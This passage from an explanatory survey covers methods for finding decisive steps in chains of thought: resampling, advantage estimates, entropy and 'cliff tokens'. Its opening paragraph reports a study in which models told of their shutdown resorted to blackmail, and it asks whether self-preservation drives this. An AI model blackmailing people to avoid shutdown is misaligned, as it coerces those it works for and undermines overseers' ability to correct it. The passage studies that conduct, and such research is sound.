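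The same selection makes the result for self-preservation more convincing, because even chains that never mentioned survival led to blackmail about as often. The category was also broad, since the sorting instructions included plans that emphasised self-preservation. However, scores this low are below what sampling noise alone would produce if the outcome were still open (about 0.01 nats for an even split), which suggests that the decision was often nearly settled by then. Resampling also keeps the same prompt, which describes the shutdown and tells the model to consider what its situation means for its goals. The experiment shows that stating a wish to survive made little difference, but Macar and colleagues agree that it doesn't settle whether self-preservation plays a role inside the models.

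### Edits that the model would not have written

Earlier researchers often tested a chain of thought by inserting sentences of their own. Macar and colleagues compared this with choosing from sentences the model itself produced at that point. In both cases, the new sentence expressed something that might deter the model from blackmail, such as doubt or an ethical concern. Sentences written by hand, by other models, or by the same model in other contexts had small and unstable effects on the blackmail rate. Sentences the model produced at that point had larger and more consistent effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail.

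The difference was smaller in the text immediately after the insertion, where the model changed its plan in 62% to 65% of cases after a foreign sentence and in 67% after one of its own. Foreign sentences thus often change the model's plan briefly, but it tends to return to its earlier plan.

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) found similar recoveries in maths, science and logic. They inserted false facts, wrong steps, random characters and other disruptions into the chains of nine reasoning models. In most cases the models still reached the right answer almost every time, often after expressing doubt with a phrase such as "wait". The researchers used only problems that all nine models had solved, which makes recovery easier. Still, when a foreign edit doesn't change the answer, we can't conclude that the chain of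 thought doesn't affect it, because the model may have noticed the edit and corrected it.

Resampling can also reveal influences that are spread across many sentences. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that favoured a wrong answer. They chose 40 chains that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and moved longer and longer portions of each chain to a prompt without the hint. The probability of the hinted answer usually rose gradually over the whole chain. Each sentence added only a small bias, so a search for critical sentences would have found little.

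### Advantage, and what text reveals about importance

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) criticise these measures in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. A KL divergence shows that the answers changed but not whether the sentence made a particular answer more or less likely, and it can be large just because probability moved between irrelevant answers. Counterfactual importance also becomes unreliable when the model nearly always writes the same sentence, because few continuations with a different sentence remain.

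They instead use the advantage from reinforcement learning,

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

Here V(s) is the probability of reaching a given answer from the text so far, and Q(s,a) is that probability after the model adds step a. In one chain, the model wrote two sentences about a possible error of its own, both beginning "Alternatively, maybe". The first had no effect, while the second raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to 94%.

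The advantage depends strongly on how predictable the step was. Suppose the model writes step a with probability p, and its other continuations reach the answer with an average probability of q. Then V = pQ + (1 − p)q, and therefore

A = (1 − p)(Q − q).

A step the model writes 99% of the time can thus change the probability of the answer by at most one percentage point, even if every alternative would ruin the solution. Du and colleagues accept this because, in their view, such a step may be logically necessary but adds nothing the policy wasn't going to do anyway. Replacing the agent's action with a random one, as Grushin and colleagues do, would give the same step a high score.

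Du and colleagues' results partly agree with those of Bogdan and colleagues. In correct answers from a small Qwen model, steps that managed uncertainty were again among those that most often mattered, but calculations were too when the model's thinking mode was on. Steps that changed the probability by more than ten percentage points were rare, making up about 2% of steps with thinking mode off.

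Such steps are also hard to recognise by reading. When Du and colleagues asked language models to pick them out, even the best scored only about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Models they trained for the task reached roughly half of that maximum on incorrect answers, but only 10% to 20% on correct ones. Some of the success on incorrect answers may be because the decisive step there is often the statement of the final answer, which is easy to spot. An explanation that picks out key sentences because they sound important is therefore likely to be wrong, especially when the answer is correct.

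### Cheaper estimates

With 100 rollouts per sentence, a chain of 144 sentences takes 14,400 rollouts. Testing every token takes even more compute. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) needed 4,047 hours on high-end graphics processors for 1,610 chains in *Cliff Tokens*, or about two and a half hours per chain.

Pooling rollouts from neighbouring positions can save computation. *Forking Fast* (2026) relies on the observation that the distribution of outcomes usually stays flat or drifts slowly for long stretches and then changes suddenly. A statistical model can look for these change points using few rollouts at each position. If the probability is constant over ten positions with 20 rollouts each, we can estimate it from all 200 rollouts, which reduces the standard error from about 11 percentage points to 3.5. Du and colleagues use a similar method with 50 rollouts per step. Their version assumes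 that the distribution is constant between changes, so it suits sudden turns better than the gradual drift that Macar and colleagues found after a hint.

To study the policy in general, an investigator can instead spread the rollouts over many chains. In the job-candidate experiment, Macar and colleagues generated 500 chains for each version of a résumé and resampled only once from each sentence. They then grouped similar sentences and averaged their effects. A single rollout gives almost no information about one sentence's effect, but the average over a group can show, for instance, that calling a candidate overqualified tends to lead to a rejection.

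### High entropy as the mark of a critical token

Huang and colleagues look for critical states where entropy is low. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead describes high-entropy tokens as critical "forks" in a chain of thought. The CARL method mentioned earlier also treats high entropy as the sign of a critical state.

Wang and colleagues measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving competition maths problems. About half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01 nats, which means the model gave one token more than 99.8% of the probability. A fifth had an entropy above 0.672 nats, close to that of a coin toss (0.693). Among frequent tokens, those with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however" and "suppose", which can start a new line of reasoning. Those with the lowest were mostly word endings and fragments of code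 or formulas.

They then trained models by reinforcement learning on maths problems with checkable answers. One version learned from all tokens and the other from only the 20% with the highest entropy. The table shows average results on six maths benchmarks.

| Base model | Accuracy, all tokens | Accuracy, top fifth only | Answer length, all tokens | Answer length, top fifth only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
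| Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 54.2% | 4,022 | 5,508 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 64.4% | 4,752 | 7,628 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6% | 70.7% | 5,849 | 7,227 |

Training on the top fifth matched full training for the smallest model and beat it for the two larger ones. Training on the other four-fifths alone worked much worse. The models trained on the top fifth also wrote longer answers, so some of their advantage may come from more reasoning.

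### Why the two criteria point in opposite directions

Language models and SAC agents get their entropy from different sources. An SAC agent is trained with an entropy bonus, so it acts less randomly only where randomness would reduce its reward too much. A language model gets most of its entropy from the text it learned to imitate. Its entropy is low where the text allows only one continuation, as in the second half of a word, and high where human writers might continue in many ways.

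Wang and colleagues similarly attribute the mix of many low-entropy tokens and few high-entropy ones to prior knowledge and the need to write readable text. They write that actions in traditional reinforcement learning typically come from a Gaussian with a preset spread, so entropy is the same at every step. That is true of some agents but not of SAC. A SAC agent keeps entropy because its objective rewards it, while a language model inherits entropy from text.

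Reinforcement learning only slightly changed which token positions had high entropy. After Wang and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter model, over 86% of the positions in the top fifth by entropy were the same as for the base model. They used no entropy bonus and advise against one, because it would also add randomness to tokens that need to be predictable.

Other kinds of training can reduce entropy even when the choice doesn't matter. Gu and colleagues asked models to pick a digit from 0 to 9 with equal probability. One base model gave each digit between 6% and 14%, but the version trained to reason gave 69% to the digit 3. The reasoning model's choice would look more critical by the entropy test, although all ten digits are equally good.

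The criteria also measure different things. Wang and colleagues' main experiment measures how useful a token is for training. Their method raises the log-probability of tokens in successful answers and lowers it in failed ones. A small change in a token's logit changes its log-probability by 1 − p times as much, where p is the token's probability. This factor is 0.5 for a token with a probability of 50% but less than 0.002 for one above 99.8%. Training therefore has little influence on near-certain tokens, even if the answer depends heavily on them.

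A further experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that a lot depends on the low-entropy tokens. They raised the sampling temperature separately for high-entropy and low-entropy tokens. The models coped much better with extra randomness at the high-entropy tokens, while extra randomness at the low-entropy tokens could make them write nonsense. Many of the low-entropy tokens are therefore critical by Huang and colleagues' standard, which is how much harm a careless choice would do.

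The formula for the advantage connects the two views. A token can greatly change the probability of the outcome only if the model might well have written something else, so a run is most likely to turn out differently by chance at high-entropy tokens. A forced mistake may do the most damage at low-entropy tokens, but the model almost never makes that mistake on its own.

### Whether high-entropy tokens change the answer

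A high-entropy token doesn't have to affect the answer. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a model that is uncertain between "company" and "company's", a case of the high entropy and low stakes described earlier. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that most tokens used to plan a solution have high entropy, but that fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens are used for planning. According to *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025), the top 1% of tokens by entropy are mostly items such as "sqrt", "times" and line breaks, while words such as "But" and "Wait" are common among the tokens to which the model had given the lowest probability. This differs from Wang and colleagues' list, perhaps because they averaged the entropy of each frequent word over all its occurrences.

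An older definition of a forking token avoids the problem because it doesn't mention entropy. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) call a token a fork if replacing it with a likely alternative leads to a very different outcome. They resampled GPT-3.5's answers at each token and found such forks in many tasks, sometimes at punctuation marks. In one answer, the model was most likely to name the correct actor until the 34th token, after which it almost always named the wrong one.

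Ko and colleagues tested most directly how such turning points relate to entropy. They ran 64 rollouts from every token in maths solutions by seven models and looked for "cliff tokens", which sharply lower the probability of a correct answer. A token counted if the measured drop exceeded ten percentage points plus a margin for noise, which made the minimum 18 points. They then checked the first cliff token in each failed solution with fresh rollouts. For Llama-3.1-8B on school-level problems, 60% of continuations from just before the cliff token were correct, compared with 23% from just after it.

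Cliffs were much more common at tokens where the model was uncertain and the sampled token was not the most probable one. Such tokens made up 18% to 62% of the cliffs, depending on the model, but less than 5% of all tokens. This is good evidence that many turning points are unlucky draws at tokens with some entropy.

Ko and colleagues also report that between 9% and 48% of cliffs were tokens that the model had chosen with over 99% probability. They regard these "deterministic cliffs" as a separate kind of failure that becomes more common in larger models. But such a token can lower the true probability of success by at most one percentage point, not 18. If the rollouts restarted correctly from each token, these cliffs must be false alarms. When success is about as likely as failure, noise alone makes roughly three tokens in 1,000 pass their test, and a solution can contain hundreds of tokens.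 False alarms would also help explain why training models to avoid deterministic cliffs improved accuracy less than training them to avoid the other kinds.

Other tests remove text instead of following the model's own draws. *Cornerstones or Stumbling Blocks?* (2026) removes individual tokens and measures how much the model's performance drops. On one maths benchmark, the drop had almost no correlation with entropy (an absolute value below 0.07). A token the model needs may therefore have high or low entropy, so selecting tokens for either would not reliably find it.

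*Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests entropy-based selection of whole sentences by deleting part of a finished chain of thought and making the model answer from what remains. Across six models, keeping the sentences with the highest or the lowest average entropy was generally no better than keeping random ones. For one model with at least half of the chain removed, random selection preserved 78% to 90% of the original accuracy, compared with 60% to 89% for high-entropy sentences and 40% to 79% for low-entropy ones. This is evidence against using entropy to find the sentences that contain the needed information. It is weaker evidence about forks, since a sentence can lead the model to the right approach without containing anything the final answer needs. Averaging over a sentence can also hide a single uncertain token.

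*Reasoning Pattern Matters* proposes using entropy only to shortlist positions. Its method selects high-entropy positions, substitutes other tokens there, and runs rollouts to see whether the result changes. The formula for the advantage supports this shortcut for finding points where a run could have gone differently by chance. About half of the tokens that Wang and colleagues measured had an entropy below 0.01 nats. When the model writes its most probable token at such a position, the probability of the outcome can change by at most 0.2 percentage points, so an investigator can skip those tokens and avoid about half of the rollouts.
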